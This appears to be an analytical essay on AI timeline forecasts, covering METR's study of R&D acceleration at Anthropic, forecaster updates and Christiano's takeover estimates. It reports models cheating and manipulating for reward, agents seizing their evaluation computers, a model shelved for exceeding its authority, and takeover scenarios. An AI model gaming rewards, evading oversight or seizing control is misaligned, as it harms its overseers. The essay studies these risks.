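Step 4 can change the dates a great deal. Suppose SAR is two years away at the historical pace of progress. If AI doubles the pace and it stays there, SAR takes one year. If the pace instead rises from 2 to 3, then 4, then 5 times the historical rate, increasing after each half-year's worth of progress, the four half-years' worth take 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 months, and SAR arrives in less than eight months.

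### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced the new forecast more than any other source. METR's staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and data on algorithmic efficiency, training compute and headcount. It also let them interview about 15 employees. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, and in a few cases the company withheld information it considered too sensitive.

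Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and they still disagreed among themselves. Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the most recent of the unreleased models raised the estimate based on benchmark scores from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. He also says that someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that progress jumped once, with the release of Claude Mythos, without a lasting change of pace.

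METR attributes most of the current speed-up to AI, with 80% as its best guess, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Some of the evidence it could publish comes from Anthropic's employees. The Indian Express reports that, in informal polls on the company's chat system, employees using its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice their estimate a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers such answers hard to interpret. Employees also said that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that AI will soon contribute more on its own.

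METR looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress from speeding up further over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, computing power or ideas for better algorithms. It found no significant ones, but it isn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. Anthropic said the details it removed might help its competitors move faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted in a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive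 and could also give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. METR has a record of careful measurement and no obvious reason to exaggerate. But it says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same access might have reached a different figure.

The result also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. 80,000 Hours explains that the company drew a line at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its AI much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything inside its AI development. In August Anthropic said that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR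 agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's latest stock-market filing says that it has now crossed its line and is evaluating the implications. Because a level of capability triggers the promised safeguards, they could slow Anthropic's research somewhat even if nobody discovers bad goals in a system.

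### Doubts about the speed-up

METR's estimate depends on how analysts treat the benchmark scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's different analyses, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at about 1.4. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability, so he leaves out that jump and gets a less steep trend. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its analysis that Anthropic hadn't redacted. 80,000 Hours, which reports the exchange, adds that the redacted evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously.

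Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the industry's best scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's scores accounted for almost all of that acceleration. Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025, when their growth rate also roughly doubled. If AI coding assistants had caused a second acceleration, the best scores might now be rising four times as fast as before 2024, but each company's scores have sped up only once. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

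The first half of this account has independent support. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. METR also lists Anthropic's unusually slow progress between 2023 and 2025 as one reason its own figure may be too high. A company that went from gaining 8 points a year to gaining 16 would double its pace, but it would be only slightly faster than a rival that had gained 14 points every year.

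The scores also come from tasks that a machine can grade, and Anthropic may not have sped up as much on messier work. METR counts this as another reason for caution. Scores can understate progress too. 80,000 Hours notes that AI's progress on mathematics benchmarks has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

The forecast date depends more on the cause of the speed-up than on its exact size. In the example above, SAR is two years away at the historical pace. It would take about 17 months at a constant 1.4 times that pace, and 12 months at a constant 2 times. If the pace instead keeps rising by the same steps as before, SAR would take about 10 months from a starting pace of 1.4 and just under 8 from a starting pace of 2. So a forecaster who accepts Ord's lower figure but thinks that AI research now accelerates itself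 should expect SAR sooner than one who accepts METR's figure and thinks that Anthropic was catching up.

### The November update

Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's results that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. If the causes of a speed-up multiply, and AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, AI's part is 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.74, close to their estimate. The same calculation gives 1.2 for METR's low value of 1.3 and 2.4 for its high value of 3, so the uncertainty is large.

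They consider a speed-up of 1.7 in overall progress a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Experiments take computing power and time, and faster researchers still have to wait for them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) cites a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which researchers have to work about seven times faster for overall progress to go 1.6 times faster.

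The result surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, they had published forecasts from the AI Futures Model. Even the most aggressive version, Daniel Kokotajlo's, put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 below 4%. Kokotajlo had also estimated a 50% chance that SAR would arrive before 2029. By METR's estimate, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the project's 2025 scenario. That scenario has two endings, one where people lose control of AI and one where they keep it.

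The model produces many simulated futures, each with different values for the unknown quantities. To use the new evidence, Lifland and colleagues kept only the futures that matched the estimate of 1.7 for November 2026. In those, the median arrival date for SAR was February 2027. When they also required AI's contribution to have been a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, SAR came later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the growth in most of the futures they had first kept.

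They compared this with several simpler methods:

| Method | How it works | When SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on the treatment of uncertainty |
| Labour uplift | Extends employees' own reports of their productivity along an exponential curve | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Extends Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
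| Uplift per index point | Extends the growing effect on software research of each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Assumes that better software alone can drive an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps the simulated futures with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

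The filtered model gives an earlier date than the simpler research-taste line for two reasons. It allows for further automation, so progress keeps speeding up. It also usually starts from a higher level of research taste, which in the median case matches that of a median human researcher by September 2026. Someone who doubts that AI's judgement was already that good has a reason to prefer the research-taste line, which puts SAR about five to seven months later.

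Most of the simpler methods ignore any further speed-up from automation, so they may give dates that are too late. The labour-uplift method could instead give dates that are too early, because employees may have overstated how much AI helps them. The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, since several of them use data from Anthropic over the same year and will all be wrong if its recent pace is temporary.

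The filtering has a weakness of its own. When a model gives less than a 4% chance to something that then happens, one explanation is that an unlikely future has come about, and another is that the model is wrong. For example, a forecaster might start out 95% confident in the model and give 5% to some rival account under which a speed-up of 1.7 had a 40% chance. After seeing the speed-up, her confidence in the model should fall to at most

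(0.95 × 0.04) / (0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.4) ≈ 0.66

Filtering keeps only the futures that match the new figure, but those futures still have the model's flaws. Lifland and colleagues looked into why the model had gone wrong and reached no strong conclusion. They say that their modelling, which they did quickly, may contain errors, but that these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

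In their overall judgement, SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and TED-AI has a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, depending on the forecaster. Mowshowitz quotes a similar result from Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's automation figures and projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. 80,000 Hours reports that in August Claude was doing about a quarter of this research from start to finish, under human supervision.

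### Computing power as a rival explanation

Tadepalli first tried to test METR's result with public data and was convinced by it. By November 22 he had changed his mind about how much AI had contributed. He points out that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, raising experimental computing power to twice its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times faster with no help from AI. Tadepalli thinks this is very likely part of what happened, because a company whose researchers become more productive should want to give them more computing power.

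Tadepalli also finds the employees' reports implausible. If AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental computing power, to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher was willing to give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that those answers imply researchers work only about 1.3 times faster and overall progress is 1.10 to 1.12 times faster. The survey leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 was already contributing, and it comes from another company. He expects that the true effect was larger, but not by much.

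If both of his figures are right, their product is about 1.38 (1.24 × 1.11). That is well short of METR's doubling but close to Ord's reading of the benchmark scores, so the two sceptical arguments are consistent. It is also within the range that METR would not find surprising.

His claim that experimental computing power mattered about as much as AI is harder to support from his own numbers. If we accept METR's doubling, a factor of 1.24 accounts for roughly 31% of it on a logarithmic scale. And if Anthropic bought more computers for experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is still partly responsible for the progress those computers brought. The distinction between AI and computing power matters for the future because a company can copy a good AI researcher cheaply, but has to pay for every additional computer and wait for somebody to build it. A speed-up that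 relies on spending is therefore more likely to level off.

Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind's progress as evidence. He had thought the race was between OpenAI and Anthropic, whose better internal models would keep them ahead. Then Google's Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon did very well on benchmarks. If help from internal AI decided who was ahead, a company with weaker internal AI shouldn't have been able to close the gap. He concedes that Google's unreleased models are probably still behind.

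### From AI research to other expert work

The more basic disagreement is about the step from SAR to TED-AI. Tadepalli says that METR's study is evidence only about how far AI can automate AI research. The AI Futures Model treats TED-AI as one more milestone that automated AI research will reach. People who expect superintelligence much later often reject this because they think that an excellent AI researcher would still lack data from other fields, and that AI research can't shorten the time it takes to collect them.

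An AI can test a new training algorithm in hours, but it has to wait for results from people to learn whether a negotiating strategy works or whether a treatment helps patients after five years. A superhuman AI researcher might invent algorithms that learn from much less data, but nobody knows how much that would help. Tadepalli finds it plausible that waiting for such results is a bottleneck, but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position.

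The chance of TED-AI before 2028 is the product of two probabilities:

P(TED-AI) = P(SAR before 2028) × P(TED-AI before 2028, given SAR before 2028)

If the first probability is 0.75 and the second is two thirds, their product is 0.5, the middle of the range that Lifland and colleagues give. Someone who accepts their view of SAR but puts the second probability at 0.2 gets 0.15. METR's study could persuade people with either estimate to raise the first probability, but it gives them no reason to change the second.

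A system's values might also affect this step. Developers can catch a cheating system most easily when a program can check its answers. In fields where results are slow to appear or hard to judge, a system that aims to please its evaluators could do poor work for a long time before anyone noticed. Developers would then find it hard to tell whether the system lacked good data or was doing untrustworthy work, since in both cases it would do well in machine learning and disappoint elsewhere.

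### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional in a personal capacity, objects to how people use METR's study as evidence of recursive self-improvement. He distinguishes two meanings of the term. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. For example, railways carried the materials for laying more railways, and programmers use software to write software. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and build its successor by itself. Ball says that, as far as anyone knows, this has never happened.

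He accepts that METR found weak recursion at Anthropic on a large and growing scale, but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion there or at OpenAI. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that human researchers usually specified them, following goals that managers had set for the company. In a point similar to Tadepalli's, he adds that companies do much of their AI research by running existing models, and that the computing power they use for this has grown enormously since METR's baseline period. On this view, the amount of computing power that companies can pay for limits how fast AI speeds up research.

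Lifland and colleagues forecast when strong recursion will become possible, so their forecast doesn't require it to have begun already. A SAR is roughly an AI capable of strong recursion. Ball agrees that weak recursion could raise AI capabilities faster over the coming year or so than ever before. The two sides therefore differ less about the near-term pace than about policy and whether the trend leads to AI that works without people. Ball would require outside evaluators, audits and incident disclosure. He opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, partly because companies also rely on AI to monitor their models and do alignment research.

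Who specifies the tasks matters for the argument about values. As long as people choose the research questions and decide which results to build on, a system's goals can affect progress mainly through the quality of each piece of work. A SAR would make those choices itself. It could favour research that serves its own goals or neglect research it dislikes, and people might find it hard to tell such a choice from an honest mistake. Research taste is a capability in the AI Futures Model, but in practice a researcher's choice of problems also reflects what the researcher wants.

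### Where values enter the forecast

Values enter these forecasts most clearly through the assumption that nobody will substantially slow AI development. Brief pauses like OpenAI's in 2026 would hardly change a forecast measured in years, but an international agreement of the kind the AI Futures Project itself recommends would change it a great deal.

The definition of SAR may also depend, less obviously, on the AI's values. A company would prefer to rely on automated researchers alone only if it trusted them to do the work. Suppose an AI can do everything the best human team can do, but fakes one result in twenty in ways that are hard to detect. The company might well keep its human researchers to check the results. Whether such an AI counts as a SAR depends on whether the definition is about the AI's ability or the company's choice. If it is about choice, better alignment could make SAR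 arrive earlier without any new capability.

METR measured how fast Anthropic progressed while using models that sometimes cheat and that people have to check, so the trend already includes any time lost to today's misalignment. Extending the trend to SAR assumes that misalignment won't grow faster than developers' ability to deal with it. Lifland and colleagues seem to expect that a misaligned SAR would still do useful research, because they warn that a company might use one for recursive self-improvement. Under that view, misalignment would make the outcome much worse but wouldn't delay it.

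### From a conditional to an unconditional forecast

Someone who wants to know when SAR will actually arrive has to include the chance of a slowdown:

P(SAR) = P(SAR | no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(SAR | slowdown) × P(slowdown)

Suppose that SAR arrives by the end of 2027 with probability 0.6 if nobody slows down and 0.1 if somebody does, and that the chance of a slowdown is 0.3. These numbers are invented, but they show how the calculation works:

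0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.45

Changing one of the inputs at a time gives the following results:

| P(SAR, no slowdown) | P(slowdown) | P(SAR by the end of 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.275 |
| 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.485 |

Here, raising the probability of a slowdown by 10 percentage points lowers the answer by 5 points, and raising the technical probability by 10 points raises it by 7. Moving the probability of a slowdown from 0.1 to 0.5 changes the answer by 20 points, and moving the technical probability from 0.35 to 0.65 changes it by 21. A forecaster who studied only the technology and narrowed that range to a single number would still have the 20 points of uncertainty from the slowdown, about as much as she had removed.

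Only part of the effect of a slowdown is due to values. Lifland and colleagues want a pause both because companies can't yet align a SAR and because China could probably steal the method for training one. Suppose two thirds of the 0.3 chance of a slowdown comes from worry about AI systems' goals, and the rest from worries about theft, misuse or jobs. Without the worry about goals, the chance of a slowdown would be 0.1, and the chance of SAR by the end of 2027 would be 0.55 instead of 0.45. Values would then account for a difference of 10 percentage points. That would matter to someone planning for 2028, but it is smaller than the disagreement between Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project.

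### Why the two parts depend on each other

The calculation above treats the speed of technical progress and the chance of a slowdown as unrelated, but faster progress may alarm people and provoke one. Amodei gave the recent acceleration as one of his two main reasons for wanting a slowdown, and Lifland and colleagues call for a pause because they think SAR is near.

Suppose that fast and slow technical progress are equally likely. If nobody slows down, the chance of SAR by the end of 2027 is 0.9 with fast progress and 0.3 with slow progress, which averages 0.6 as before. The chance of a slowdown is 0.5 with fast progress and 0.1 with slow progress, which averages 0.3 as before. If a slowdown leaves a 0.1 chance of SAR either way, then:

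- With fast progress, the chance of SAR is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
- With slow progress, it is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.28.

The average is 0.39 instead of 0.45, although the averages that went into it are unchanged. A slowdown is most likely in the futures where SAR would otherwise have come soonest.

The formula is still correct, but it requires the probability of SAR in futures where no slowdown happens. In this example, 64% of those futures have slow progress, so the probability is about 0.51. A modeller who simulates the technology without slowdowns instead estimates the probability of SAR if nobody slowed down, however fast progress was, and gets 0.6. Using 0.6 in the formula overstates the probability of SAR.

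The same dependence affects how a forecaster should respond to news. Suppose she gives a slowdown a 0.1 chance, and gives SAR a 0.35 chance without a slowdown and a 0.1 chance with one. Her overall chance of SAR is then 0.325. She reads METR's study and raises the chance of SAR without a slowdown to 0.6. If she leaves the chance of a slowdown alone, her overall chance rises to 0.55. If she thinks the study will also alarm governments and raises the chance of a slowdown to 0.4, her overall chance rises only to 0.40, a third of the increase she would otherwise have made.

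Faster progress could also make a slowdown less likely. A company that expects a SAR within months has a lot to lose by stopping, particularly if it thinks its rivals won't. Governments need time to negotiate, and under the filtered model's median of February 2027 they would have had about three months from the forecast. A slowdown that began in the summer of 2027 would come after SAR in more than half of that model's simulated futures. So the 0.1 chance of SAR despite a slowdown should be higher when progress is fast.

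Lifland and colleagues published their forecast quickly because they wanted people to act on it. They would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If people do as they ask, SAR will probably not arrive in 2027, and nobody will find out whether it would have arrived without the pause.

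## Surveys and expert judgement

Lifland and colleagues state that their forecast assumes nobody deliberately slows AI down. In a survey, the question writers decide whether to tell respondents to assume that research continues undisturbed or to let each respondent allow for a slowdown, and the same date means something different in each case.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed in autumn 2023. Together, they gave "high-level machine intelligence" a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In a survey of 738 respondents a year earlier, the 50% date was 2060. Both surveys came before reasoning models, so their dates are outdated, but the wording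 of their questions is still a good guide to what such a date includes.

AI Impacts defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It told respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption, so the date does not depend on whether employers or regulators accept a capable system. It also told them to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

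That assumption clearly rules out a world war, but whether it rules out a deliberate slowdown is less clear. One respondent might regard a worldwide ban on large training runs as a major disruption and so ignore it. Another might reason that the rest of science would carry on, or that a ban would not be negative, and give a later date to allow for one. The published figure averages over both readings.

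The instructions don't mention AI systems' own goals, so respondents who expected an unwilling or untrustworthy system to slow research could allow for this. But the question about what past progress had depended on covered five inputs: researchers' effort, cheaper computation, work on training data, funding and better algorithms. Respondents estimated how much slower progress would have been with half as much of each. All five are capability factors, so the answers can't be used to judge how much researchers think values matter.

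In a separate question, AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median respondent gave 5% to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The question didn't specify an arrival date, so that 5% covers both early and late arrival. An analyst could check whether respondents who expect early arrival also expect worse outcomes, but a correlation might only mean that some people worry more about AI in general.

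Small changes in wording had large effects. The forecast date for a 50% chance was 2047 when AI Impacts asked when machines could do every task, but 2116 when it asked when all occupations would be fully automatable. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

Questions about control had a similar problem. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A different group was asked about the same disaster caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and its median was 10%, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. If wording alone can double a probability or move a date by 69 years, this kind of survey could easily miss a delay of a year or two caused by AI systems' goals.

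### The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. The resulting report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives a median 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system has to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

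The year 2050 is therefore not the date by which the experts think AGI is as likely as not. If one person held both median views, her overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

She would reach 50% only when her conditional chance rose to 62.5% (0.5/0.8), some time after 2050. This is approximate because the medians may come from different people.

The condition also means that temporary and lasting slowdowns affect the forecast differently. A treaty that delayed AGI from 2040 to 2060 would move the conditional date, because AGI would still arrive before 2100. A ban that lasted all century would lower the 80% instead and leave the conditional date unchanged. An insurmountable technical obstacle would do the same, so the remaining 20% combines technical doubt with expectations about what people will decide.

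Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, asks when the first "weakly general" and "general" AI systems will be devised, tested and publicly announced. In July 2026, the median forecasts were August 2028 for weakly general AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for general AI, from about 1,900. To qualify, a weakly general system has to do well on a school mathematics exam and at an old video game, among other things, and a general one has to assemble a model car.

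Metaculus doesn't tell forecasters to assume that research continues undisturbed, so they have to allow for a slowdown. They also have to allow for secrecy. If a company built a qualifying system and shelved it for exceeding its authority, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, the Metaculus date could move even though the capability already existed.

| Question | What respondents assume | How a deliberate slowdown affects the answer |
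|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, date | Science continues without major negative disruption | Depends on how the respondent reads the assumption |
| AI Impacts, outcome | High-level machine intelligence exists at some point | Only if the respondent thinks a later date changes the outcome |
| Forecasting Research Institute, date | AGI arrives before 2100 | Delays move the date, but a ban lasting all century does not |
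| Metaculus, date | Nothing about slowdowns | Moves the date |

Of these questions, only those from Metaculus produce dates that include the full effect of any slowdown. Its dates are much earlier than the others, even though including slowdowns should make them later. The most likely reasons are that its tests are easier and its forecasters are a different group. The difference between two surveys' dates therefore does not measure how much delay people expect from slowdowns.

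### What respondents to the digital minds survey named

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, mainly specialists in digital minds, AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters. They asked respondents to give dates and explain them. A digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience, which is not the same as a superintelligence. The median estimates were a 20% chance that digital minds would exist by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

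Respondents named technical influences such as new AI architectures, the current pace of AI progress and whether present methods will stop improving. The human choices they named were regulation, a decision not to create digital minds, a race between the United States and China, and actions by the US government that had shortened timelines. The barrier they named most often, by far, was an earlier catastrophe, including human extinction or loss of control.

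No respondent's reported reasons about timing included whether an AI system would be willing to build digital minds. Respondents did mention AI systems' goals when explaining whether digital minds would ever exist. Some thought AI systems that had disempowered humanity might create digital minds out of curiosity, while others thought a superintelligence might have no reason to. The timing answers involve goals indirectly when they mention loss of control, because people can lose control to an AI only if it is pursuing something.

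The respondents who allowed for a catastrophe were giving an unconditional forecast. Suppose one of them gave a 65% chance of digital minds by 2100, allowing for a 13% chance that a catastrophe comes first. Assuming no catastrophe, her forecast would be 0.65/0.87, or about 75%. The 10-point difference comes from the risk of catastrophe, not from how hard digital minds are to build.

Respondents gave these reasons in their own words, so somebody who never mentioned AI systems' goals may still think they matter. Caviola and Saad list a consideration if even one person raised it. The results also depend on who was surveyed. The median estimate of the chance of digital minds by 2040 was 50% among the AI research and policy experts, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the seven professional forecasters. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people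 who already consider digital minds likely or important.

### Asking about both factors at once

None of the questions above is about how alignment would change the date. Metaculus comes closer with a question on whether researchers will solve the "control problem" before weakly general AI exists, but that covers only which happens first. A forecaster might answer no because she thinks alignment is hard or because she thinks AI will arrive soon, and her answer wouldn't show which.

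A survey could instead ask for two AGI dates, one assuming that researchers solve alignment first and one assuming that they don't. The answers would be easy to misread. Suppose a forecaster thinks that alignment has no effect on the speed of AI research. She is sure that researchers will solve alignment in 2040, and thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2035 or 2045. She would answer 2045 to the first question and 2035 to the second, because researchers will have solved alignment by 2045 but not by 2035. A reader could wrongly conclude that she expects alignment to delay AGI by ten years.

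A better question would describe a change in the near future and hold the present level of AI fixed. For example, researchers could ask experts when they would expect superintelligence if auditors found next month that the leading models reliably pursue their developers' goals, and when they would expect it if auditors found the opposite. The gap between the two dates would better reflect how much the experts think values affect the timeline. It would still be a belief, because only one of the findings can come true and nobody could check the date given for the other. The experts would also have little evidence for that date beyond the short delays of 2026.

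### Christiano's case for a fast takeoff

A survey reduces each expert's views to a few numbers. Paul Christiano explained the reasoning behind his own numbers in three public lectures in Toronto, beginning on November 9, 2026. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and he now leads the Alignment Research Center. Although the OpenAI Foundation appointed him in September to its board and to the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, he spoke only for himself in the lectures.

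His argument about timing relies on recent gains in AI capabilities. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he cited a benchmark of jobs that take freelancers about ten hours. He said AI systems did under 2% of them acceptably a year earlier and about 40% by the time he spoke. He also argued that AI brought more progress in mathematics during October than in the previous decade. BetaKit (2026) reports that he then asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but said it also gets far more money and attention because companies want to automate their own research.

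The comparison with mathematics is the weakest step, because a computer can check a formal proof, whereas a new training method may need a costly experiment before anyone knows whether it works. Christiano put the chance that AI progress keeps accelerating at about two thirds, up from 50% two months earlier, and said that the data deserve little confidence. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* reports a September statement in which Christiano had already said that fully automated research could bring more algorithmic progress in six months than there has been in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

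### His separate argument about takeover

Christiano defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person facing the US military. A very capable AI that did as people asked would not meet this definition, so he has to argue separately about what goals AI systems would have.

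Christiano argues that training produces models that pursue high scores, and that they increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Developers can penalise cheating, but sometimes a model learns to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. In the Hugging Face incident, agents pursuing a score ended up in control of the computers that ran their evaluation. Christiano thinks a takeover attempt would go much the same way, except that the agents would also have to treat humans as obstacles and aim for complete control.

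An AI that took over its own grading could also stop there. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) lists several ways this could happen: the AI might get its reward and want nothing more, it might decide that going further was too risky, or people might notice in time. Mowshowitz suspects that many people reject Christiano's conclusion because they doubt that one such incident could grow until nobody could reverse it. Someone could have this doubt about the outcome and still accept every date Christiano gives.

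Christiano connects the two arguments through the speed of progress. In his September statement he said that an intelligence explosion would make alignment harder and failure more damaging. Developers would have less time to find bad goals in their systems, and in the podcast he added that their methods of assessing risk probably aren't good enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong. He expects people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without much better alignment.

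In this account, bad goals delay superintelligence only if people respond by slowing down, because models whose goal is a high score will still do research. Christiano thinks people will probably need to slow down, but he worries that a slowdown could fail if someone steals a powerful model, or the method for building it, from the company that paused. He therefore wants developers to slow down now and improve their security, so that they can stop later if they have to.

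### Checking his figures

News reports attribute several different probabilities to Christiano's lectures. Some of them come from other sources, and some depend on a condition that headline writers can easily leave out.

| Event | His estimate | Condition | Where he gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence within a year | About one third | Development doesn't slow | Podcast, November |
| Takeover within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% | None stated | Podcast, November |
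| Takeover within a year | Significantly more than 10% | Developers go at full speed | Podcast, November |
| Takeover, no date given | About 50% | Developers take the fastest and easiest path | First lecture |
| Takeover within three years | "High risk", no number | None stated | First lecture |
| Catastrophic loss of control | 4% within one year, 15% within three | None stated | September |

Christiano gave the one-third chance of superintelligence in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, not in the reported parts of the lectures. His 50% risk estimate is for a path he doesn't expect developers to take, and he hopes the real probability is much lower. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours mentions this condition when he first introduces the figure, but then speaks of driving the risk "down from 50%", as if that were the current risk.

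*Член на борда на OpenAI* (2026), from the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, attributes a different figure to Christiano, a chance of perhaps 20% that misaligned AI will make normal life impossible within a year. That outcome includes collateral damage as well as a takeover, so the figure is compatible with a takeover risk of around 10%. The quotation is also translated and second-hand, so it deserves less weight than the transcripts. The time frames also vary. Christiano spoke of a material risk within six to 12 months in his first lecture, while BetaKit quotes "six to 18 months" from his second.

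Dividing the 10% by the one third doesn't show that he gives a 30% chance of takeover once superintelligence exists. The one third is conditional on nobody slowing down, while the 10% seems to include the possibility that somebody does. A takeover might also happen before AI meets a strict definition of superintelligence.

In September, Christiano put the chance of catastrophic loss of control within a year at 4%, according to Infobae, citing Gizmodo. By November, his estimate of takeover was nearer 10%. He named two recent reasons for expecting faster progress, both about capability: AI's results in mathematics and computer science research, and METR's findings at Anthropic. If they also explain the higher takeover estimate, then Christiano thinks the outcome depends strongly on when superintelligence arrives. Separate survey questions about the date and the outcome would not reveal this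 link.

### How much weight one expert deserves

Christiano says he has no quantitative model behind these numbers and no set of similar past events to compare with, so each is a subjective opinion. His views have also changed a lot. In a 2023 interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel described Christiano's timelines as "relatively modest", at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Christiano now says his clearest mistake was to expect slower progress than has happened. This suggests he is willing to change his mind, but it doesn't establish that his new dates are better.

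He also has some influence over what he is predicting, because as a member of OpenAI's safety committee he can help decide whether one of the leading companies slows down. He gave the lectures partly to persuade people to act. Infobae repeats Gizmodo's observation that some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from urgency, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider only that.

Other experts shortened their timelines in the same weeks. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz thinks many went too far, partly because they were making up for having changed their minds too little before. He advises people to prepare for both upheaval in 2027 and a fairly normal 2029. He also warns that critics will treat an uneventful 2027 as proof that the worried experts were wrong.

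An uneventful year would count against them only a little. Suppose somebody is equally inclined to believe Christiano, who gives superintelligence a one-third chance within a year, and a sceptic who gives it 2%. If the year passes without a slowdown and without superintelligence, her confidence in Christiano should fall from 50% to

(2/3) / (2/3 + 0.98) ≈ 0.40

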